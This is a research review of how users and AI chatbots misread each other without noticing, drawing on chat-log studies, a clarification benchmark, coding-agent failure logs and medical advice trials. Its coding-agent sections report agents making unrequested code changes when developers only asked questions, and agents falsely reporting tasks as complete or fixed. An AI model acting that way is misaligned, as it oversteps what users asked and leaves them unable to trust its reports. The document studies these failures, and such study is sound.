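Failures may cluster because some conversations are harder than others, rather than because one misunderstanding leads to the next. If one conversation in five is hard, and users have to address a failure in 40% of their turns in hard conversations and 5% in easy ones, the overall rate is 12%. Most conversations with an early failure are hard ones, so the rate in the turn after a failure is about 28%, even though the first failure did not cause the second. That is close to the rise in WildChat.

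A 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which Bensen summarises, provides better evidence of a causal effect. They found that models were far less reliable when a task was underspecified and spread over several turns than when they received it in a single turn. Once a model had relied on a wrong assumption, it typically failed to recover. This makes sense, because the model's earlier replies remain in the conversation and influence what it writes next.

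All these figures concern trouble that someone noticed or researchers could measure. When a misreading goes unnoticed, the user's next turn may even count as an advance.

### A test of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict what a user would do after the chatbot's reply, given only the opening request. It scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They then selected requests for which its predictions were both correct and confident.

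On RIFTS, a model should ask a clarifying question if the user would otherwise have to settle a doubt or address a failure, as with the request "I need to remove a heart." It should ask a follow-up question if the user would probably build on the reply, and otherwise it should just answer.

The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed but only about 2% of the time when one was. A program that never asked anything would have scored about 24% on the test set, so the low scores mainly show that these models almost never asked.

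It is less clear that the models should have asked every time. RIFTS includes "What causes tailbone pain?" among the requests that need clarification, but a list of common causes might be a good start. It puts a request to predict a football match in the same group, partly because the models of the time had no access to current information. A model that can search the web might not need to ask anything.

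Every model in the study is now well behind the best available, and the conversations are older still. Current models may ask more often, so the 2% in particular may not apply to them. More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem, though. Bensen cites Liu and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis of Laban and colleagues' results, which argues that models fill gaps with what most people would mean. Liu and colleagues think making a model larger improves its sense of the typical user but doesn't tell it what a particular user wants.

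### Is training to blame?

Developers train many language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings how to score replies. Shaikh and colleagues cite criticism that reward models favour longer replies, which could help explain why chatbots over-respond so often. Human raters may well share this preference, since participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment trusted longer explanations more. But this evidence is about length and does little to explain why models ask so few questions.

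Another likely cause is that raters often judge one reply at a time. Suppose 70% of people who write "make this shorter" want a light trim and 30% want a single paragraph. If raters give 9 out of 10 to a reply that does what they wanted and 3 to one that doesn't, a light trim averages 7.2. They might give a clarifying question 5, because it hasn't shortened anything yet. Training on these ratings would teach the model to guess rather than ask.

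Now suppose that raters judge the whole conversation. Each rater answers the question, gets the right version one turn later and gives it 8, so asking now scores higher than guessing. Raters who didn't write the request may be even less likely to reward a question, because they may not realise that the user could have meant something else.

This argument is plausible, but Shaikh and colleagues' logs can't confirm it because they don't show how anyone rated the models during training. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with ratings of single replies and the other with ratings of whole conversations, and count the questions each asked.

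Ratings probably aren't the whole explanation. Shaikh and colleagues point out that models tend to respond as if following instructions even before developers train them to, probably because they have learned from so many instructional articles. They also suggest that models may have a limited ability to work out what people know and think.

The models could ask questions when told to. When their prediction model flagged a request, the researchers added an instruction to clarify or follow up, which raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 24% to 54%. So the low scores were at least partly due to the models' default behavior. But the prediction model decided when Llama should ask, so the result doesn't show that Llama could have made that decision itself.

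### What fluent replies hide

When a person misunderstands a question, the answer may come late, begin with "um" or sound slightly off, which helps other people notice. In *Sound is essential for observers to accurately assess unsuccessful conversations*, observers who could hear the conversations judged accurately how well they had gone. Observers who watched without sound overrated the unsuccessful ones because they missed the questions and silences that showed people were struggling. Hesitation is also lost in a typed chat, although the questions are still visible.

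Users are left with only the content of the reply to judge by, and it can easily look normal because it would have suited someone who meant something else. Cleverbot often gave irrelevant replies, so its users had plenty of chances to notice a problem. A better model's misreadings can be harder to notice because it is more likely to give a sensible answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask.

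People can also become overconfident when language is easy to follow. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intention more when they heard Spanish than when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern. Both groups felt more confident with the language closer to their own, which helped explain the larger overestimate. A model's fluent prose may have a similar effect, although the study did not involve AI.

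A rough calculation shows how much the missing cues could matter. Suppose a person and a model each misread 10% of requests, but the person gives some sign of 70% of those misreadings and the model only 20%. When a reply shows no such sign, the chance that the request was misread is about 3% for the person and 8% for the model. A user who trusts a normal-looking reply from the model as much as one from a person would therefore underestimate the risk by more than half.

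Models depend on users for cues too. Pütz argues that chatbots rely on people's feedback to handle trouble in a conversation, without understanding what has gone wrong. A user who hasn't noticed the misreading gives no such feedback. One who has may open a new chat and try again, as many WildChat users did within half an hour. Unless the model has access to the earlier conversation, it has no sign that anything went wrong there.

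## How common are unnoticed misreadings in real use?

Nobody has measured how often users and models misread each other without noticing. The closest evidence comes from using models to search chat logs for failures that users never mentioned. Logs from coding agents also contain many misreadings that developers did catch.

### Failures that users never mentioned

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They drew the conversations at random after removing instant refusals and explicit or adversarial chats. Claude labeled 62,557 of the conversations as containing some kind of failure.

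| Label | What it means | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | The user did not catch the failure or did not react to it | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | The user corrected the model, repeated the request or showed frustration | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to some failures but not to others | 5,557 | 9% |

Claude also sorted the failures that users let pass into eight types. The closest to a pragmatic misreading is the *silent mismatch*, in which the model serves a different goal from the user's but the reply is plausible enough that neither party flags it. It is one of the three most common types, each of which occurs in more than 7.6% of the conversations and is more common than all 7,632 visible failures combined. The other two are the *walkaway*, in which the user leaves with the request unresolved, and the *confidence trap*, in which the user accepts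 a confident false answer. A conversation can have several labels.

Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing, and visible failures with software development. A programmer usually notices when code doesn't run, but only the person who asked for a poem can tell that its mood is wrong. This also makes silent mismatches hard for an outside annotator to judge.

### What a user's silence can mean

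In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. A failure there would count as invisible whatever the user thought of the reply. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. If all the visible and mixed failures came from longer conversations, single-message conversations account for about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or nearly three-quarters.

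A user who doesn't object to a flawed answer may have believed it, fixed the problem herself, given up and opened a new chat, or found the answer good enough. For example, a user might ask for five short cat names, get three short ones and two long ones, pick a short one and leave. An annotator could reasonably mark that reply as a failure, even though the user got what she wanted.

Among users who don't react to a bad answer, only those who believed it failed to notice the problem. Potts and Sudhof's definition of "invisible" covers both users who did not catch the failure and users who did not react to it, so it doesn't separate those who believed the answer from the rest. They instructed Claude to treat the absence of any signal as evidence of a walkaway.

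The logs may also represent ordinary users less well than their size suggests. In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They found that 4,335 used versions of a prompt that went viral in 2023, which asks ChatGPT to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. All of these came before October 2024, and they make up about a quarter of the sample up to then. The results often didn't match what the user had specified. Potts and Sudhof left these conversations out of most of the follow-up's analysis, but they don't mention removing them from the 100,000, which come from much of the same period.

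The follow-up also compared users by how skilfully they used AI. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. But the most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations and the least fluent in only 24%, perhaps because fluent users attempted harder tasks. Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 21 of every 100 conversations for the least fluent users and 14 for the most fluent, a much smaller difference. Some of the difference comes from the method, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated users as more fluent if they questioned and refined the model's replies, which also makes failures visible.

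### Can a model tell what the user wanted?

In Potts and Sudhof's study, three models tagged each conversation for any of 63 signals, such as the user correcting the model or the model missing the user's intent. Claude then judged whether there had been a failure, based only on a short summary of the tags, not the conversation itself.

Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their decisions about failures when they worked from these summaries (Cohen's kappa 0.84), and on 86% when they read the conversations instead (kappa 0.62). Potts and Sudhof chose the summaries because agreement was higher. However, two annotators who read the same summary tend to agree even if the summary is wrong.

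Agreement was lower on the tags that matter most for pragmatic misreadings. Kappa was 0.55 for whether the model had missed the user's intent and 0.20 for whether it had made a silent assumption. WildChat doesn't record what users thought of the replies, so nobody could check the labels against the users' own accounts.

People find these judgments hard too. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), annotators often couldn't tell whether a user who asked an assistant to run code or produce an image expected it to do so or was testing what it would do.

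### A rerun with newer models

Potts and Sudhof also took 2,000 single-message conversations from WildChat and had four newer models answer them: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original replies and under 10% for the new ones. Most of the failures in the new replies were still invisible.

The drop in failures is good evidence of progress, though Claude Opus 4.6 was both the grader and one of the models graded. The finding about invisibility means much less, because no user saw the new replies and so none could have objected to them. It is still unknown whether people notice a current model's failures more or less often than they noticed GPT-4's.

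The tags suggest that newer models still fill gaps without asking. Annotators found that the original replies went ahead without clarifying in 39.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. Both rates fell by less than half, while failures overall fell by more than three-quarters. This evidence is only suggestive, because the annotators agreed poorly on both tags and going ahead without a question is often the right choice.

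The original replies also give reason to doubt the main figures. If single-message conversations produced about 36,000 of the failures in the large sample, then about 57% of those conversations failed. In the rerun's sample of 2,000 such conversations, the original replies failed 41.7% of the time. That gap is too large to be chance, so the overall failure rate may depend a good deal on how the researchers drew or labelled the sample.

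### Why 79% is not a rate of misreading

The 79% is a share of failures, not of conversations. Invisible failures occurred in 49% of the conversations, and many of these failures were false statements that the user accepted rather than misreadings.

Even an unmentioned mismatch between a request and a response may not be a misreading. For example, a model that writes twelve lines when the user asked for a fourteen-line sonnet may have understood the request and miscounted.

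The labels describe what the model did wrong, so they also miss most cases in which the user misreads the model. If ChatGPT truthfully told Caldass that she needed no visa, an annotator might well record a success, because the exchange wouldn't show what she had concluded from it. The café owner's misreading of a polite warning would be just as hard to find. The 7.6% figure for silent mismatches leaves out some misreadings and also counts some cases that aren't misreadings, so it can't serve even as a minimum for pragmatic misreadings.

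### Misreadings that developers caught

Coding agents leave detailed logs, and developers tend to complain when something goes wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected, and found 16,118 such episodes.

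The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes (about 4,300). Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of these to requests that left out something important. The 44.10% figure is uncertain because two human annotators agreed on the cause of an episode only 65% of the time.

In one episode, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. It called this pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate by hand. Infinite scroll would have suited someone who only wanted a long list to load in portions, but this developer apparently expected separate pages. It is debatable whether the misreading was pragmatic, because a more exact phrase, such as "numbered pages", would probably have prevented it.

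In a clearer case, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides to a narrower format, when the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. The agent understood the words but treated a question as an indirect request. Tang and colleagues found this repeatedly among cases in which agents did more than they were asked. Developers asked a question or requested an explanation, and the agents made unwanted changes to the code.

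Agents gave inaccurate accounts of their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. For example, a developer asked an agent to check that a task was finished and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the developer then hit a database error. Such reports are false statements rather than misreadings. Developers are less likely to complain about a true report that leaves out an obstacle.

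These figures complement Potts and Sudhof's, because Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers pointed out. The figures therefore don't show how many problems went unnoticed. They also miss those that developers noticed but corrected in the code without complaining in the chat. The two sets of figures can't be combined into a total, because one comes from people using early versions of ChatGPT for all sorts of purposes and the other from programmers who published their logs.

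Tang and colleagues' checks show how easily a model annotator can overcount. They told GPT-5.4 to record a problem only if the developer had objected, but a second pass rejected 46% of the 29,896 candidates GPT-5.4 returned. About two in five of these rejections were mainly because GPT-5.4 had criticized the agent's actions when the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 remaining candidates to be real. Potts and Sudhof's annotators had a harder task because they were looking for failures to which the user had not reacted at all, so they could not use an objection as a check.

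### What users found out later

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of coding sessions that was first released in April 2026 and had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September. Tang and colleagues used 5,785 sessions from the first release, so the two studies are not independent. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

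The pushback found in half of all turns includes users adding missing details and reporting ordinary bugs, so the figure doesn't measure how often misreadings occur. But some of these turns show how a user can go on believing something false until they test the result. In one session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken.

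The worst sessions are probably missing from the collection. The logging tool saves a session along with the code the user keeps, so a user who throws away everything the agent wrote leaves no record. Models gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to about 59 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a zero.

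How researchers define a problem can change the result even more. Tang and colleagues' figures come to about 18 inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which Transluce, an AI research organisation, found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Some sessions contain several inaccurate reports and the samples differ, but given the tenfold gap, the two teams were probably also counting different things.

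Some users discover a problem only after the session is over. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a model to find 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. They sorted these failures into 23 categories. One user believed an agent's report about its changes to 15 files and later discovered that the agent had not properly updated one of them. Another wanted recommendations about a piece of work, but the agent started rewriting it, the same mistake as taking "can you suggest some changes" as an order to make them.

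Cases of agents exceeding their role in this way made up only 0.8% of the failures in the posts. But people post about what annoys or surprises them, so this figure is a poor measure of how common the mistake is. Mittal and colleagues tested for this bias by surveying 73 experienced users. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had let them down, then described five of the categories and asked whether they had experienced each one.

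Without prompting, only 36 people recalled a specific, relevant failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When shown descriptions, participants reported experiencing all 23. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the categories, the number of people who recognised a failure from its description had almost no correlation with how often it appeared in Reddit posts (rank correlation 0.03) or in unprompted memories (−0.06).

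Reading descriptions of failures helps people remember the ones they noticed, but not the ones they never discovered. Participants tended to report more experience of the categories they considered easier to notice (correlation 0.46). They also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. A survey is therefore likely to undercount the most serious misreadings.

### What would a valid estimate need?

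Abbaschian points out that researchers can identify a misunderstanding that nobody recognised only if they have a record of the conversation and an independent way to establish what the speaker meant. Chat logs supply the record, and users are the obvious source for what they themselves meant.

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, built a browser extension that lets users submit the transcript of a ChatGPT conversation with a note of what they were trying to do, how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 25 students contributed 194 usable conversations. Two researchers read each transcript alongside the student's notes and counted a failure only if the notes or the rating suggested that the student had not achieved their goal.

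They found 45 failures, although the average rating was 4.19. The most common type was misinterpretation, in which the model answered a different question from the one the student meant, with 15 cases, or about 8% of all the conversations. The notes also revealed problems that were not visible in the transcripts. For example, one student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about 10% of the information had been wrong.

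Students reported failures in 12% of the conversations with a single message. In Potts and Sudhof's rerun, annotators found failures in 41.7% of the original single-message conversations. The students used newer models and chose which conversations to submit, so the two rates are only loosely comparable. Still, users may well be easier to satisfy than annotators, or less aware of what went wrong.

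The students could report only the failures they knew about. To find the others, researchers would have to ask users what they took the answer to mean. If a user asks a model for a pharmacy near the station, researchers could ask her right afterwards what she wanted to know, what she now believes and what she plans to do. If she says she is about to walk there and buy her medicine, they can check whether the pharmacy is open. They could also ask the model about opening hours in a copy of the conversation. If the model has no information about them, the researchers have found a misreading that the transcript alone would not have shown.

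A direct question such as "Did you think it was open?" might make her doubt something she had taken for granted a moment earlier, or lead her to report a belief she never had. The researchers should therefore ask open questions first and record her answers before telling her anything. They should also ask whether she suspected a problem during the conversation, since a misreading she noticed but didn't mention should be counted separately. A second interview some days later would catch errors she discovered only when she acted on the model's answer.

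Estimating how common unnoticed misreadings are would require a random sample of conversations, including short and apparently successful ones, because users who choose what to submit will leave out the misreadings they don't know about. Privacy makes such a sample hard to collect. Ojewale and colleagues told their students not to submit sensitive conversations, but those may include the medical and personal questions for which a misreading matters most.

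If 5% of conversations contained an unnoticed misreading, 2,000 interviews would measure the rate to within about one percentage point either way. Interviews on that scale would be expensive, but a smaller number could be used to correct a model's labels for a much larger collection. The correction is

r = (f − b) / (a − b)

where r is the true rate of misreadings, f is the share of conversations the model flags, a is the share of real misreadings it flags, and b is the share of other conversations it flags by mistake. The interviews supply a and b.

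Suppose an annotator model flags 13.5% of conversations, and the interviews show that it catches 80% of real misreadings but also flags 10% of the conversations without one. The true rate of misreadings is then (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms. Researchers would need to measure the annotator's two rates again for each new group of users and each new model studied, because when a model writes more convincing replies, its misreadings may be harder for both users and the annotator to catch.

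## What harm has been traced to misreadings?

To trace a harm to a misreading, researchers need to know what the user meant, what the model wrote, how the user understood it and what she did next. Very few records contain all of this. Most of the useful evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have run a large trial with invented illnesses and doctors have described a real poisoning.

### A trial of medical advice

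In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published a trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to handle medical scenarios as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list for that scenario.

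The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
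|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as participants with a model did, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the participants with a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

In a public summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues say people are better off using online searches or their own judgment than the models. The results support this for identifying medical conditions, but not for choosing where to get care, which probably matters more to a patient. The trial therefore gives little reason to think the models would have led people to worse care than a search engine, but it does show that participants missed out on most of the models' medical knowledge.

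### How the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened in conversations where the model never suggested a relevant condition. One came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average, about 69%, is 26 percentage points below what the models achieved when given the full scenario.

Participants also often left relevant conditions out of their answers after the conversation had mentioned them. Fewer than 34.5% of answers included a relevant condition, so at most about half of the conversations that mentioned one can have led the participant to name it. The true share may be lower, since some participants probably thought of the condition themselves.

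The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. So they shortened the list but chose from it only slightly better than chance. This hurt their scores, because the scoring rewarded any list with at least one relevant condition and didn't penalise wrong conditions.

Participants may have misread what the model's answers implied about how likely each condition was. Someone who sees three possible causes of a headache might assume that the first is the most likely, or that the most alarming is listed only as a precaution. But the researchers didn't ask participants how they had interpreted the list. Two participants explained their choices in ways that suggested they saw the model as human-like, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

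### Which of these failures were misreadings?

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

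A patient may leave out a symptom or a detail, such as the location of a pain, because she doesn't know it matters. This differs from leaving something unsaid because it seems obvious, as when a user asks an agent to delete old documents and expects it to know that she wants to keep her current work. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) similarly argues that chatbots need to ask about things patients may not realise are relevant.

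An omission can still lead to a misreading if the model infers from the patient's silence that she has no other symptoms. Her silence is weak evidence of that, because she can follow Grice's maxim of Quantity only if she knows what information the model needs.

The clearest misreadings occurred in two conversations where the model wrote mostly about a single term in the participant's message, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Neither term was central to the scenario. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details about the patient's life, and some participants passed these on. A model that treats every detail as relevant can easily mistake one of them for the main subject.

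The working test, whether the reply would have suited someone who meant what the replier assumed, gives different verdicts on the failures in these conversations:

| What happened | A misreading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote mainly about an incidental term | Yes | The reply would have suited someone asking about that subject |
| The participant left out symptoms and the model didn't ask | Unclear | It depends on whether the model took silence to mean there were none |
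| The model recommended calling part of a US phone number, then Australia's emergency number | No | The numbers were no use to a UK participant, whatever they meant |
| The model told someone with a terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to lie down in a dark room | No | The advice was unsafe for anyone with those symptoms |
| The participant withheld a symptom to test the model | No | The participant chose to do this |
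| The model suggested a relevant condition and the participant left it out | Unclear | The participant may have misunderstood it, disbelieved it or forgotten it |

Another participant described the same headache in very similar words, and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek emergency care. Only this participant said the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the different advice, but the first participant's symptoms were alarming enough without that detail.

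The researchers did not classify the conversations this way. At least two of the 30 contained a misreading, but 30 is too few to estimate how much of the overall loss came from misreadings. The largest loss occurred between the model's suggestions and the participants' answers (the last row of the table), and we can't tell from the transcripts whether misreadings caused it.

### Three longer conversations

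*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of the longest conversations from the same trial. Two experts rated them with a method designed to assess how medical school applicants deal with patients. The models were generally polite but rarely asked the targeted questions a doctor would.

In one conversation, a participant described abdominal pain so bad that they curled up. The model replied that the symptoms were likely to be short-lived. The participant then explained that the pain had been going on for months and that they had vomited twice in the last week, and the model called this a cause for concern. Its first reply probably passes the test, since it might have suited someone whose pain had just started. The participant's correction also exposed the misreading.

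The same participant then asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day. The model said it could not find any information about this. The model did not answer the question, and the case fails the test because the reply would have been inadequate under any interpretation of it.

In another conversation, a participant playing a new mother said she was exhausted, breathless and had almost fainted. A friend had told her she looked pale and might have postnatal depression. She asked for all the conditions that could cause her symptoms, and the model listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, but not postnatal depression.

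She had asked for every possible cause and named one herself, so she could reasonably take its absence from the reply as a sign that her friend was wrong. But nothing in the reply suggests that the model had considered that cause, so this conclusion would be a misreading, much like Caldass's in the visa case. The transcript doesn't show whether she drew it, because she next asked whether her situation was urgent.

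A third participant said they had a bad pain after large meals and asked whether to see their GP. The model replied that seeing a GP is always a good idea for "persistent or severe abdominal pain". The participant had already called the pain bad, but the model left them to decide whether it was severe enough. They said they would go. Someone else could have read the same reply as a polite way of saying they didn't need to go.

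Everyone in these conversations was acting, so no one was harmed. Real patients can feel where a pain is and how bad it is, which may help them describe it and notice advice that doesn't fit. But they may be frightened, or too ill to read a long reply.

### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models have far more medical knowledge. But the models in the trial already identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, so more knowledge won't help much if users still leave out important symptoms or don't recognise the right suggestion. No rebuttal of the trial appears to have been published, and a *Publisher Correction* only fixed the labels on a figure.

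In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in July 2026 with four scripted patients, who each began with a vague message. One wrote, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." This patient revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can be life-threatening.

Nine of the 12 first replies from the three models, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave advice on managing the problem at home before the model had learned anything more. Eight of the 12 asked at least three questions about urgency, so newer models ask more than the ones in the 2024 conversations. But in the vomiting case, none of the first replies asked about chronic illness or regular medicines.

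A model that organises its reply around food poisoning may be giving too much weight to the patient's guess. The patient can also misread the reply, because home-care advice from a doctor usually implies that the doctor has considered whether it is safe to stay at home. These models didn't yet have enough information to do so. In a separate example, ChatGPT's reply included a question about medical conditions, but only after a long list of advice and warnings. Hua and colleagues point out that a sick patient might stop reading before reaching the question.

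When the scripted patients stated an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep, the models corrected it in eight of nine cases. So the main risk was with patients who didn't state their plans. The scripts can't show how real patients would have reacted, and simulated patients may be a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients in their own trial, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores were unrelated to real participants' scores on the same scenarios.

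Hua and colleagues also describe an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice changed more often, usually towards less urgent care, when the message included a claim that family or friends had played down the symptoms. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that a test of single answers doesn't reflect normal use, because people are meant to give the chatbot more context through follow-up questions. That criticism is fair, but in Bean and colleagues' sample, more than half of the participants who began with partial information never added any symptoms.

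The best evidence on real symptoms comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a medical chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, and the other four were designed to draw out more information before reaching a final diagnosis. A diagnosis counted as accurate if one of the chatbot's five suggestions matched what a clinician had told the user. Accuracy was on average 27.57% higher for the four versions that drew out more information.

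This suggests that much of the first loss in Bean and colleagues' trial came from leaving users to decide what to mention. The comparison did not measure the second loss, because it scored the chatbot's suggestions, not users' conclusions. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could help. It compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. Its results do not appear to have been published.

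### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a medical report, describes the best-known case of harm. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. His blood bromide level was more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

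The patient recovered over three weeks in hospital and was able to explain what had happened. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to try removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

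According to the report, he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". If so, the model may have answered a general question about chemistry when he meant one about food. He had been reading about diet, so he may have asked what could replace chloride without mentioning food. Expecting a relevant answer, he would have taken the reply to be about food, and there would have been no obvious sign of a misunderstanding.

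That exchange would pass the test for both the model and the man. Bromide is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a cleaning product, and replacing salt with it would have been reasonable if the model had meant that it was safe to eat. The man discovered the mistake only after it had made him ill.

However, the doctors never saw his chat logs and couldn't tell whether he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes a misunderstanding about purpose plausible, but it can't show what he typed or read.

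Whether this was a pragmatic misreading depends on small details of the conversation. If he asked for a salt substitute to eat and the model recommended bromide, the model gave dangerously wrong advice and he understood it correctly, so there was no misreading. If the model told him that bromide was for cleaning and he ate it anyway, the decision was his, and that wouldn't be a misreading either.

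Press coverage can blur this distinction. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that ChatGPT suggested replacing table salt with sodium bromide, and that the doctors asked it about removing chloride from the diet. The medical report describes a more general question that did not mention food. A reader of the press account would conclude that ChatGPT had recommended eating a poison, but the medical report leaves open whether ChatGPT understood that the patient was asking about food.

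### Why harm is hard to attribute

Evidence about what chatbots write is much easier to collect than evidence about what happens to people afterwards. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which both experts and non-experts judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to be correct. The test didn't measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late. Another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly relied on what they said they would do.

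Even a complete transcript might not show that a misreading caused the harm, because the user might have done the same thing without it. Suppose 5% of people with a certain symptom wait too long to see a doctor whatever they read, and 10% do so after misreading a chatbot's reply. The share of delays among the people who misread it that the misreading caused is

(10 − 5) / 10 = 50%

So half of those who misread the reply and waited too long would have waited anyway, and researchers usually can't tell from a patient's record which half she belongs to. A trial with a control group can estimate that share for a population, but only if the researchers also record who misread what. Bean and colleagues' trial had a control group but didn't record misreadings.

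The man with bromide poisoning is an easier case in this respect, because few people would think of eating sodium bromide unprompted. It is much less certain that a misreading prompted him. His interest in nutrition, his decision to experiment on himself and the ease of buying sodium bromide online also contributed.

The harm in documented travel cases has been less serious. Caldass's missed flight probably resulted from a misreading, if her account of the conversation is accurate. Pollard missed a conference in Chile because ChatGPT gave him false information about visas, which is a factual error rather than a misreading. The message about a lost job and tall bridges was invented for a test, so it shows a danger but doesn't document any harm.

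The cases that come to light are also likely to be unusual. Doctors discovered the bromide because a strange blood result made them look for a poison, and the man later mentioned ChatGPT. If a patient misreads a reassuring reply and sees her GP three weeks late, the GP has no particular reason to ask what she read beforehand. The patient may not connect the delay with the chatbot either, especially if the reply was accurate.

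## What reduces unnoticed misreadings?

A model that asks a clarifying question before answering can prevent a misreading that neither side would have noticed. Repair can't do this, because it starts only after someone suspects a problem. In the medical conversations, patients left out symptoms and the models often didn't ask about them.

### When is a question worth asking?

A question takes up every user's time, including the time of users the model would have understood anyway. *Value of Information* (2026) treats the decision as a trade-off. The model estimates how well it would do by acting now, and how well it would do on average after hearing the possible answers. The net value of a question is

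net value = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

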